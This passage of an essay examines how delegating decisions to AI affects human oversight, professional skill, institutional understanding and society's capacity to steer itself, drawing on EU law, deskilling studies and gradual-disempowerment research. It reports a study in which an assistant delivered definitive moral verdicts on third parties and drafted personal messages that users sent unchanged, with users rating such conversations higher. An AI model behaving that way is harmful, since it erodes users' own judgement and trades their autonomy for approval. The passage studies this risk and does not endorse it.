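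The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an office could have an official sign every decision. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes regulatory guidance that rejects such token review and requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court might treat the recommendations in the benefits office the same way, but a claimant would first need evidence that the officials always defer to them, which would be hard to get because the office holds the records.

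The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change and later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft by the member states had dropped it. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiations on the whole package were expected to continue well into 2027.

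Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Systems that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits count as high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Leaseurope, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

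An office can try to escape Article 22 just by having a human reviewer, whereas Article 14 concerns what the reviewer is able to do. Yet the official in the benefits office could have everything that Article 14 prescribes. She understands the system, knows about automation bias and has a button that reverses the system's recommendations. She does not press it, because she would usually be wrong to. Lawmakers can require the office to let her override the system, but she would still lack a good reason to do so.

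### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable without solving their problems. An agency can answer critics by saying that a human has the final word. If the system then does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that human.

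In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending, in sentencing as long as the scores came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence. The court thus relied on judges to control a program whose maker would not disclose how it calculated the scores.

Green's argument mainly concerns bad systems and needs adjusting for good ones. If a benefits system makes a third as many errors as the staff, its accuracy is a reason to use it. But claimants who read that an official decided their case would still be misled about who judged it. Voters could not properly debate whether to hand these decisions to software, because officially the staff still make them. Green would have agencies justify to the public both an algorithm and any human oversight they propose for it, rather than leave the problem to individual reviewers.

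### The case for human review

Some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect use a program that scores the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Green also acknowledges that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

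These screeners had heard what the caller said and could look up records about the family, so they knew things the system did not. This suggests that a review is more useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks. An official who rereads the same file as the system will mostly add her own mistakes. If she calls the man with the bad back, she may learn what the form left out. She can also notice that a rule produces an absurd result in his case, which is a traditional argument for giving officials discretion. But calls take time, and an office that bought its system to save staff may not want to pay people to make them.

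Review can also reveal when a system has stopped working properly. In the benefits office, officials and the system disagree about 15 times a week. If a faulty update raised the system's error rate from 2 to 20 per cent, that would rise to about 45. The office could notice the change within a week or two, even though no official could tell which of her own disagreements were correct. The officials' judgement would then be useful even though they normally defer to the system.

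This safeguard works only if officials decide at least some claims before they see the recommendation, which takes the office more time. Officials must also remain about as good at deciding claims as they are now, but people may lose skill when their answers rarely count.

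## How unused judgement is lost and not passed on

An official who defers to an AI system for years may forget how to judge a claim by herself. A younger colleague who has always had the system may never learn how. The ministry may then close its course on assessing claims because nobody seems to need it. Experts often lose a skill while novices fail to acquire it and institutions stop teaching it, but these three changes have different consequences for Jonas's imperative.

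If only today's experts lose the skill, the loss ends with their careers, as long as newcomers can still learn it from somebody. If one group of novices fails to learn it, the next can do better, provided that teachers, real cases and training posts still exist. But when institutions stop teaching it, future generations lose the means to learn it. Only this last loss threatens, by itself, the future possibility that Jonas wanted to protect. Losses among experts and novices matter to his argument mainly because experts teach the skill now and novices will have to teach it later.

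### Experts who get used to AI

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors measure its quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

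*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives several reasons for caution. The patients in the two periods differed, and statistical adjustment may not have corrected for this. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

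The Polish result also raises doubt about how much the software helps. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with such software and 36.7 per cent without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some of this difference arose because doctors who were used to the software had become worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou thinks the design of each trial would have to be checked to find out.

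Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting decline in polyp detection. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which did not differ significantly from their rate before they had it.

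Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on it, since it did not help them find more polyps. The trial could have missed a modest change among the inexperienced doctors, because three of them performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

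Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without the software did not fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their work, calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are less sure, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which would offset a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish finding a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design that allows other explanations.

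The Polish doctors may have lost a habit of attention rather than an ability. In an experiment cited by Zhou and by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. People who are used to an alarm may search less carefully without it, but they may recover the habit within weeks. A loss of judgement could be harder to reverse. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this holds in other professions, surgeons who work with AI might lose their judgement about when to operate before they lose their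 manual skill.

### Novices who learn with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place if AI helps them with the work. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

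The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the typical programmer without AI had to resolve three errors, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. Finding faults is also the skill people most need when their job is to check what an AI system has written.

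Quiz scores varied widely with how the programmers used the assistant. Four had it write everything and averaged 39 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65 per cent. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more whichever approach they took. The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, a model well behind today's. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which leave even less for the user to do.

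In a pilot of the experiment, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Employers who tell trainees to practise unaided may likewise find that some use AI anyway.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar effect in school mathematics. Their randomised trial in autumn 2023 involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers, and some without AI. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper's abstract, the ordinary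 chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the protective version by 127 per cent. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without it. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of such research. Out of 1,686 papers on AI in education, they found 52 with strong causal evidence. Students who had AI produce their work often did worse when they later worked without it. Students who used it to understand new material only sometimes learned more. In two of the newer studies, American college students who learned unfamiliar material with a general chatbot did better on later tests without AI, the opposite of the Turkish result. Walker and colleagues think the difference may lie in how students use the chatbot,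 but say the evidence doesn't establish this.

One study in the review used a natural experiment. After the release of ChatGPT, students on a mathematics platform spent less time on text-based practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. The evidence is useful because nobody had told the students to use AI.

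No study in the review shows whether gains from AI last, and the follow-up tests it describes as showing retention were given three days to a week after the lesson. Long-term harm is just as uncertain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Jošt and colleagues (2024) that followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks and found that those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. But weaker students may rely on AI more, which could explain the result.

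AI can also make novices better. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who first learned colonoscopy with detection software later did better on measures of quality than doctors with conventional training. The study was retrospective and compared only six doctors, but there is a plausible reason why colonoscopy might differ from programming. Detection software marks a spot that the trainee must still examine, so she may learn where to look, while a code generator can produce finished work. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, distinguishes a scaffold, which helps a person exercise judgement, from a replacement, which delivers the result and removes the opportunity to exercise it. The same program can be either, depending on the task and on what the institution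 rewards.

### How teaching stops

Much professional training takes place at work rather than in courses. A junior lawyer checks documents for a partner and learns which problems the partner takes seriously. Economists call this tacit knowledge, because nobody can fully write it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that an apprentice learns the rules of an art by watching and imitating, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself."

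An employer trains a junior lawyer in return for her routine work. If software does that work more cheaply, the employer loses this reason to keep her, even though senior lawyers are still in demand. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes this among programmers as the skill pipeline problem. Companies hire fewer juniors, and those they do hire learn less. The shortage of senior staff appears only later, because a junior whose training suffered in 2025 would not have done senior work until 2030 to 2035.

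*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model to show that automation can slow the transmission of skill even if no junior loses a job. The model has as many novices as experts, and each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. If production requires four novices per expert, the best quarter of experts can employ and train all the novices. If machines then take over half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two novices, so the next-best quarter of experts also take some on. Output rises immediately, but half of the novices now learn from less skilled experts who previously had no novices, and so become weaker teachers themselves.

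The novices would gladly pay to stay with the best experts, since this would raise their later earnings. But they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it can neither verify nor repossess. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. But Ide also points out that if the software saves experts enough time to run more projects, the best ones may end up with more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, because young workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to AI, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where those workers go instead.

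This is a milder loss than the one Jonas feared, because in the model the best experts still pass on their skill, but to fewer people. A profession dies out only if those experts take no novices at all. This could happen without anyone choosing it. An employer who trains a junior pays for the training and may then lose her to a competitor, so each employer has a reason to leave training to others. Clients don't complain about the shortage of trained people while AI does the work well.

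### When recovery becomes impractical

Suppose a country has 3,000 experts in some kind of judgement, such as assessing whether a child is safe at home. Their careers last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, so 100 retire every year and 100 newcomers replace them. If AI takes over the assessments and training stops, the number of experts falls by 100 a year. Half are gone after 15 years and all of them after 30.

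The number of experts understates how quickly the chance of recovery shrinks, because those who remain also have less time left in which to teach. After *t* years, their remaining working lives add up to 50 × (30 − *t*)² years. If a novice needs five years with an expert of her own, dividing that total by five gives the number of novices they could still train:

| Years without training | Experts left | Their average experience | Novices they could still train |
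|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15 years | 9,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20 years | 4,000 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 22.5 years | 2,250 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 25 years | 1,000 |
| 25 | 500 | 27.5 years | 250 |
| 30 | 0 | – | 0 |

When half of the experts have left, the profession has lost three-quarters of its teaching capacity. But the average experience of those who remain has risen from 15 to 22.5 years, so a minister who looked only at the quality of the staff might conclude that the profession was stronger than ever.

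If the country resumes training after 25 years, it can produce 250 new experts by the time the last of the old ones retires. If each new expert practises for five years and then trains one novice at a time, it would take about another 30 years to get back to 3,000 experts. If the country had resumed after 15 years, it could have trained nine times as many people before the old experts were gone.

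These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they are based on the assumption that experts keep their skill while AI does their work. If half of the remaining 1,500 could no longer assess a family without the system, only 750 could teach. A temporary lapse like the one Pedersen and colleagues suspect in Poland would matter little, but a lasting loss of judgement would end teaching years earlier. The figures are pessimistic in another respect, because a good teacher can often take several novices at once.

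Recovering a skill becomes impractical when training would take longer than the people who depend on the skill can wait. There is no fixed year when this happens, because it depends on why people want the skill back. If a court suddenly forbids the system, the country needs assessors within weeks, and even 1,000 out-of-practice experts may be too few. If citizens decide over a decade that they want human assessors again, 250 teachers could be enough. Delegation may therefore stop being revocable many years before the last expert retires.

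Even after 30 years, people could rebuild the skill from nothing, because somebody must have built it the first time. But the first assessors learned by making mistakes with real families, and a country with a reliable AI system would have good reason not to allow that again.

### Records and AI tutors

Even if a country foresees the loss, asking its experts to write down what they know may not prevent it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ide quotes, argues that no set of instructions can be complete, because a complete set would be too expensive to write and people need judgement to apply instructions.

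The United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material it had produced for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when more was needed, two decades later, few records of the process existed and almost all the staff who knew it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material had faults. According to an account from the Los Alamos laboratory, an original ingredient had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers could not have recorded its importance because they had not known about it. The engineers eventually succeeded, after years of delay.

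Better records would help more in some professions than in others. Judges publish their reasons, and lawyers have learned from these reports for centuries. An assessor's file on a family usually contains her conclusion and the facts that support it, but seldom what she noticed and rightly ignored, or what made her ask one more question.

AI tutors could supply some of what records lack. A system that has learned from thousands of expert decisions may reproduce distinctions that the experts never put into words, so some of their skill could survive in it even if people lost it. It could also give a novice hundreds of practice cases and respond immediately to each, which few human teachers have time to do. The protective tutor in the Turkish trial shows that good design can avoid much of the harm of an ordinary chatbot, and some of the studies that Walker and colleagues reviewed found real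 gains in learning.

But an AI tutor can teach a novice to agree with it without teaching her to notice when it is wrong. In medicine, she can often check both her answer and the tutor's against an outside result, such as a laboratory's finding on whether a growth was an adenoma. No such test can show whether an official was right to leave a child with his parents, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and people may disagree about how much risk to accept. If novices can check their answers only against the tutor's, they will learn its errors too.

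A country may also want the skill back because it no longer trusts the AI system or has lost access to it, in which case the AI tutor may be unusable for the same reason. AI tutors are therefore more promising for preserving a skill while human experts can still check what novices learn than for reviving it afterwards.

### Moral deskilling

Assessing a family takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and people might lose the two in different ways. The philosopher Vallor (2015) raised this possibility in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. Sociologists had long debated whether machines deskilled craftsmen such as machinists, and Vallor applied the idea to moral skills, practical abilities such as seeing what a situation requires and responding in the right way.

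The argument starts from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts. Someone may know that she ought to be fair and still be bad at it, just as a person who has only read about swimming may swim badly. She needs repeated practice, examples to follow and the chance to see how her actions turn out. If technology removes the opportunities to practise, she will not develop the skill, and without moral skills she cannot acquire practical wisdom or a good character. Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. An army whose weapons choose their own targets, for instance, gives young officers little experience of deciding when to hold fire.

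Vallor argued that technology could also raise moral skill, and did not think decline was inevitable. A machine that lifts a bedridden man may leave his daughter rested enough to listen to him. A program could show an official that she has treated two similar families differently, and she may learn to notice such differences herself. But Vallor thought that market and cultural forces were not pushing technology in that direction.

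The comparison with machinists is imperfect because a machinist practises his craft only at work, whereas people have to be fair and patient with their children, neighbours and colleagues. An official who leaves every claim to the system may therefore keep her moral skill by using it elsewhere. Vallor's argument cannot settle how far moral skill in private life carries over to decisions at work, because that is an empirical question.

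People have also begun to delegate moral judgement in private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for disempowerment potential. The paper defines this as the risk that a conversation will lead users to distorted beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but rates were much higher in personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, the assistant passed definitive moral judgement on a third person. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

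Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential, and such conversations became more common over time. A company that trains its assistant to please people might therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Even a low rate can affect many people, since one in every 1,000 conversations adds up to 100,000 if there are 100 million in total.

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations and did not test whether anyone's judgement deteriorated. A man who has an assistant write to his estranged brother passes up a chance to find the words himself. But he may have asked for help because he was already bad at this, and he might learn something from the draft. To find out whether his judgement deteriorated, researchers would have to observe how he deals with people before he starts using the assistant and again a year or more later.

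There is very little direct evidence that AI reduces moral skill, because the experiments on doctors, programmers and pupils tested polyp detection, coding and mathematics. The Defining Issues Test, from the 1970s, asks people which considerations matter most in a written dilemma, so it measures reasoning about a problem that somebody else has identified. A test that Muriel Bebeau and colleagues developed for dental students in the 1980s comes closer to what Jonas meant by receptivity. The students heard recorded conversations with patients and responded as the dentist would, and assessors scored whether they had noticed the ethical problems. A ministry could test its officials similarly by giving them files that contain an important human fact without pointing it out, then repeating the test after they have worked with an AI system for two years. Until somebody obtains such results, moral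 deskilling by AI remains a plausible hypothesis with indirect support.

### Capacity dissolution

An institution can stop understanding its own decisions even if many of its people remain skilled. Yao calls this capacity dissolution. It happens when people can no longer explain, challenge or repair the work they delegate, even if the results keep improving. Yao writes that "each link assumes that another link still understands the work", while the person affected sees only the finished decision.

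Through a series of sensible steps, a child protection service could reach a point where nobody can give parents the whole reason why the state wants to take their child. The assessor no longer asks why the system rates a family as high-risk, because the supplier's specialists understand its ratings. The specialists know how the program weighs the data, but assume the ministry had good reasons for deciding which harms count. The ministry set those priorities years ago and relies on assessors to report any that work badly. A judge who hears the parents' appeal assumes the assessor has looked into the case. Each of these people is competent, and each assumption may have been true when the service adopted the system.

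Deskilling affects what a person can do unaided, so a test of the assessor would reveal it. Capacity dissolution affects the connections between people, and everyone in the service could pass such a test even if it had occurred. To detect it, an inspector would have to follow a single decision along the chain, asking each person what the decision rests on and whether they know this themselves or are relying on someone else. The chain is harder to follow when AI systems supervise each other, because several links may have no person to ask. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* describes this kind of supervision in financial trading, where surveillance programs look for abuses by trading programs.

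Yao deliberately tests the argument against a hard case, in which AI carries out every task flawlessly once people have set its goals. Someone must still decide whether the goals are right, give reasons to those affected and change the practice if it turns out to be harmful. Yao assumes that AI has no authority over such matters, which critics will reject if they think a good enough system should also choose the goals. Yao also does not measure how often institutions dissolve in this way. The analysis still identifies a risk for anyone who wants people to keep setting the goals, because people may leave themselves unable to tell whether the system is pursuing those goals.

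Yao does not ask every citizen to understand every system, and accepts that people can stop learning many routines without harm. For Yao, understanding matters most where a decision is important, where others take it as evidence of human judgement, and where the people affected need a way to challenge it. Yao proposes that, before installing a system, institutions ask what people will stop learning if it works.

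Nobody is clearly responsible for that question when training is spread across many institutions. A university may shorten its course in child protection because it expects students to learn the work on the job. The services may stop taking trainees because they expect to hire assessors who trained elsewhere. The ministry may see a full register of qualified staff and conclude that somebody is still training new ones. In the example of the 3,000 experts, the register would still look full for years after the last newcomer joined.

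## How a society can lose the power to steer itself

A country that has stopped training child protection assessors can start again if voters insist on it. This requires a government that still responds to voters and can overrule the companies that supply its software. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken this kind of control throughout society. They define gradual disempowerment as the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They argue that it could happen without a hostile AI system or any sudden advance in technology.

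### Explicit control and dependence

People control institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thought, which gives them a reason to serve people even when nobody demands it. A government that neglects an epidemic, for example, loses tax revenue and soldiers as well as votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

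Governments have seized property and committed genocide while depending on human labour. But that dependence still set an outer limit on what they could do, because a regime that starved everyone would have had nobody left to farm or fight for it. If AI systems did the farming and fighting, that limit would disappear.

Explicit control would then weaken as well. A strike works because the employer loses output, so it has little effect on an employer who can replace the strikers with software overnight. People without wages also have less money to withhold from companies they dislike. Some incentives are already harmful. A company that earns more the longer people use its app has a reason to make the app addictive, and AI could help it do that.

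### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60 per cent, a figure that has changed little in over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. Companies grow and roast coffee because customers will pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody pays them to work.

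Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI may take over the more complex tasks too, and employers have several reasons to let it. They can copy an AI system instead of training each new employee, and they don't pay social security contributions for software. A company that has a person check every decision may be too slow to compete with one that doesn't. People also have less reason to learn a job they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled staff gives employers another reason to automate.

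Wages may not give much warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse before it takes over the last ones. A government that judged workers' position by their pay might believe until quite late that automation was good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today because they own shares or receive state benefits, but they have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the absolute form, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford food even though entertainment costs almost nothing. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* doubts that huge numbers of people would die, for example from starvation. The relative form is the harder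 test for Jonas's imperative, because people could live well throughout and still lose the power to choose their society's direction.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between ideas and practices to spread and survive. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members had to be celibate, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. AI systems could keep producing and recommending texts for a doctrine like theirs even if it no longer had any believers.

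Microsoft's Bing chatbot was an early example of culture spreading through AI. In 2023 it sometimes displayed an emotionally volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies can show the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

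They also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Societies needed decades to learn to deal with spam and addictive social media, and AI may produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can learn to resist them. Even without such harm, human culture could flourish yet become marginal. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, but their cultures have limited influence on the states they live in.

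Culture matters particularly here because it shapes what people want. People who lose their jobs may still want them back, but people whose culture has taught them that AI should make all important decisions may not want to make any themselves. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, describes how this could affect the economy. Teams of people and AI might express values that the people would not have expressed on their own, yet still outcompete people working without AI. Important work would then move away from human values even though people took part in all of it. Severe distortions were rare in those conversations, so this is a possibility rather than a description of present workplaces.

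### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. A government with automated weapons and surveillance might not need anyone's cooperation, and could break up protests before they grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI to find out what rights they had.

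States that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence of what happens when a government does not need its citizens' taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the state provides free schools and hospitals and does not tax its citizens' wages. But Saudis cannot elect a national parliament, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of comfort without political influence, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

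Norway also became rich from oil and has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Norway is only a partial test, however, because most of its adults still work and pay taxes, and the state still relies on them to run it.

People can lose influence over the state without any change to the constitution. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and gradually remove it, while people keep the right to vote. It calls short-sighted policy the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment. That seems too strong, because a far-sighted government would also face pressure to automate if its rivals did. But a government that never looked beyond the next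 election would be especially unlikely to notice that its citizens were losing influence.

### How a loss in one system speeds the others

Using one of these systems to make up for a loss in another can weaken people's control over the system they turn to. If AI takes most jobs, for instance, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would give people money to spend, but point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. People would have less power to control the state at a time when they needed to control it more than ever.

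*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should introduce a token tax, a tax on the use of AI, soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters still have influence. But a government that depended on this tax for revenue would have a reason to want more AI and, like an oil state, less reason to care whether its citizens had work.

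A government could protect people from manipulative AI by controlling what AI systems may say, but it would then have more power over what voters read. Giving voters more direct power over the state might not help, since manipulative AI could influence how they vote. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The favourable laws and opinions they obtain make it easier to replace more workers.

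Specialists may overlook this problem because each expects a solution from a field they know less well. Commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compare this to a bystander effect. An economist may assume that the state will redistribute income, while a political scientist assumes that voters will keep the state in check and a media scholar assumes that regulators will keep voters informed. Each assumption may be reasonable if the other systems still work, but all three can fail together.

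A society can lose the power to steer itself even when every AI system does what its owner asks. A firm's AI cuts costs, a ministry's AI shortens queues, and a companion app keeps a lonely man company. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from generally capable AI to the displacement of workers and then to a loss of autonomy. Chin notes that intervening at the start is difficult because people want AI to be capable.

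Chin cites as a historical precedent the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost a trillion dollars off the value of American shares. Trading firms had automated over many years, but prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, which shows how gradual automation can lead to a sudden failure. The crash is a weaker precedent for lasting disempowerment, because regulators still had the power to respond and introduced new trading halts within weeks.

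### When the loss becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. Extensive automation alone does not meet these conditions. The second condition concerns whether a society can regain control, just as revocability concerns whether a single delegation can be withdrawn. According to the paper, people must also judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Losing influence over whether the state may detain people would qualify, for example, but losing influence over the design of shipping containers hardly would.

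*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of one person who consults an AI adviser. It measures her disempowerment as what she could have achieved at the start without the adviser minus what she can now expect, both judged by her original goals. As the adviser's influence over her grows, she can secure less if she ignores its advice, even though her goals have not changed. Help from a benevolent adviser lowers her measured disempowerment.

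Suppose an investor could once earn 4 per cent a year by herself. After ten years with an excellent AI adviser she earns 6 per cent, but without it she would now earn only 1 per cent. Subtracting 6 from 4 gives minus 2, so by this measure she is not disempowered. Yet her ability to earn by herself has fallen from 4 per cent to 1. Jonas's imperative concerns what people will still be able to do, so it requires us to look at that ability separately. The model also leaves out changes in her goals, which are just as important according to the argument about culture.

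### Jonas on cumulative technology

In the 1973 essay, Jonas described technology as driving itself forward through "cumulative self-propagation," in which each change alters the conditions under which people make the next one. Success rewards the abilities that produced it, and people must then keep using those abilities to manage and extend the artificial environment they have built. Jonas called this a positive feedback and remarked that "nothing also entraps like success." He warned that the accumulation might consume "the very condition of itself."

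Jonas's account fits gradual disempowerment well in describing how one step leads to the next. An office that automates its easy decisions has more data and fewer experienced staff, so it naturally goes on to automate the difficult ones. But Jonas thought that technology increased human power while narrowing people's idea of themselves, until they saw themselves mainly as makers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people might stop being even that. Applying Jonas's account to AI therefore extends it, because he feared what people would do with too much power and said less about their losing it.

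Delegating work to AI would also worsen a problem Jonas raised, that the non-existent have no lobby. He said that later generations cannot complain until "the culprits" are gone, and asked what force could represent the future in the present. Until now, states' self-interest has partly filled that role. A state that will need engineers, nurses and taxpayers in 30 years has a reason to educate children today, and to care somewhat about children not yet born. If AI is going to do that work, the reason disappears. Later generations would then depend entirely on the goodwill of people now alive, which Jonas considered an unreliable basis for policy.

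### Many reasonable delegations

Jonas wrote that what matters in modern technology is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed." He also observed that distant dangers mostly seem innocent at first because they start small. Together, these remarks suggest how a society could violate his imperative even if no member did so alone.

Suppose a country has 200 public offices that assess families, claims or prisoners, and each considers leaving its decisions to AI. An office that has delegated can take its decisions back only with teachers from offices that still decide for themselves, and each of those can supply enough teachers to restart four others in the time the public can wait. The directors of the first 160 offices to delegate can each truthfully call the step revocable, because the remaining 40 could restart them all. After one more office delegates, the remaining 39 can restart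 only 156 of the 161 in time. Once all 200 have delegated, none can restart.

Each director did much the same thing, comparing error rates and choosing the better system. The 161st director's choice put only five offices beyond timely recovery, and the last director's choice removed the means of restarting only four. Whether each delegation could be revoked depended on what the other offices did, which no director controlled.

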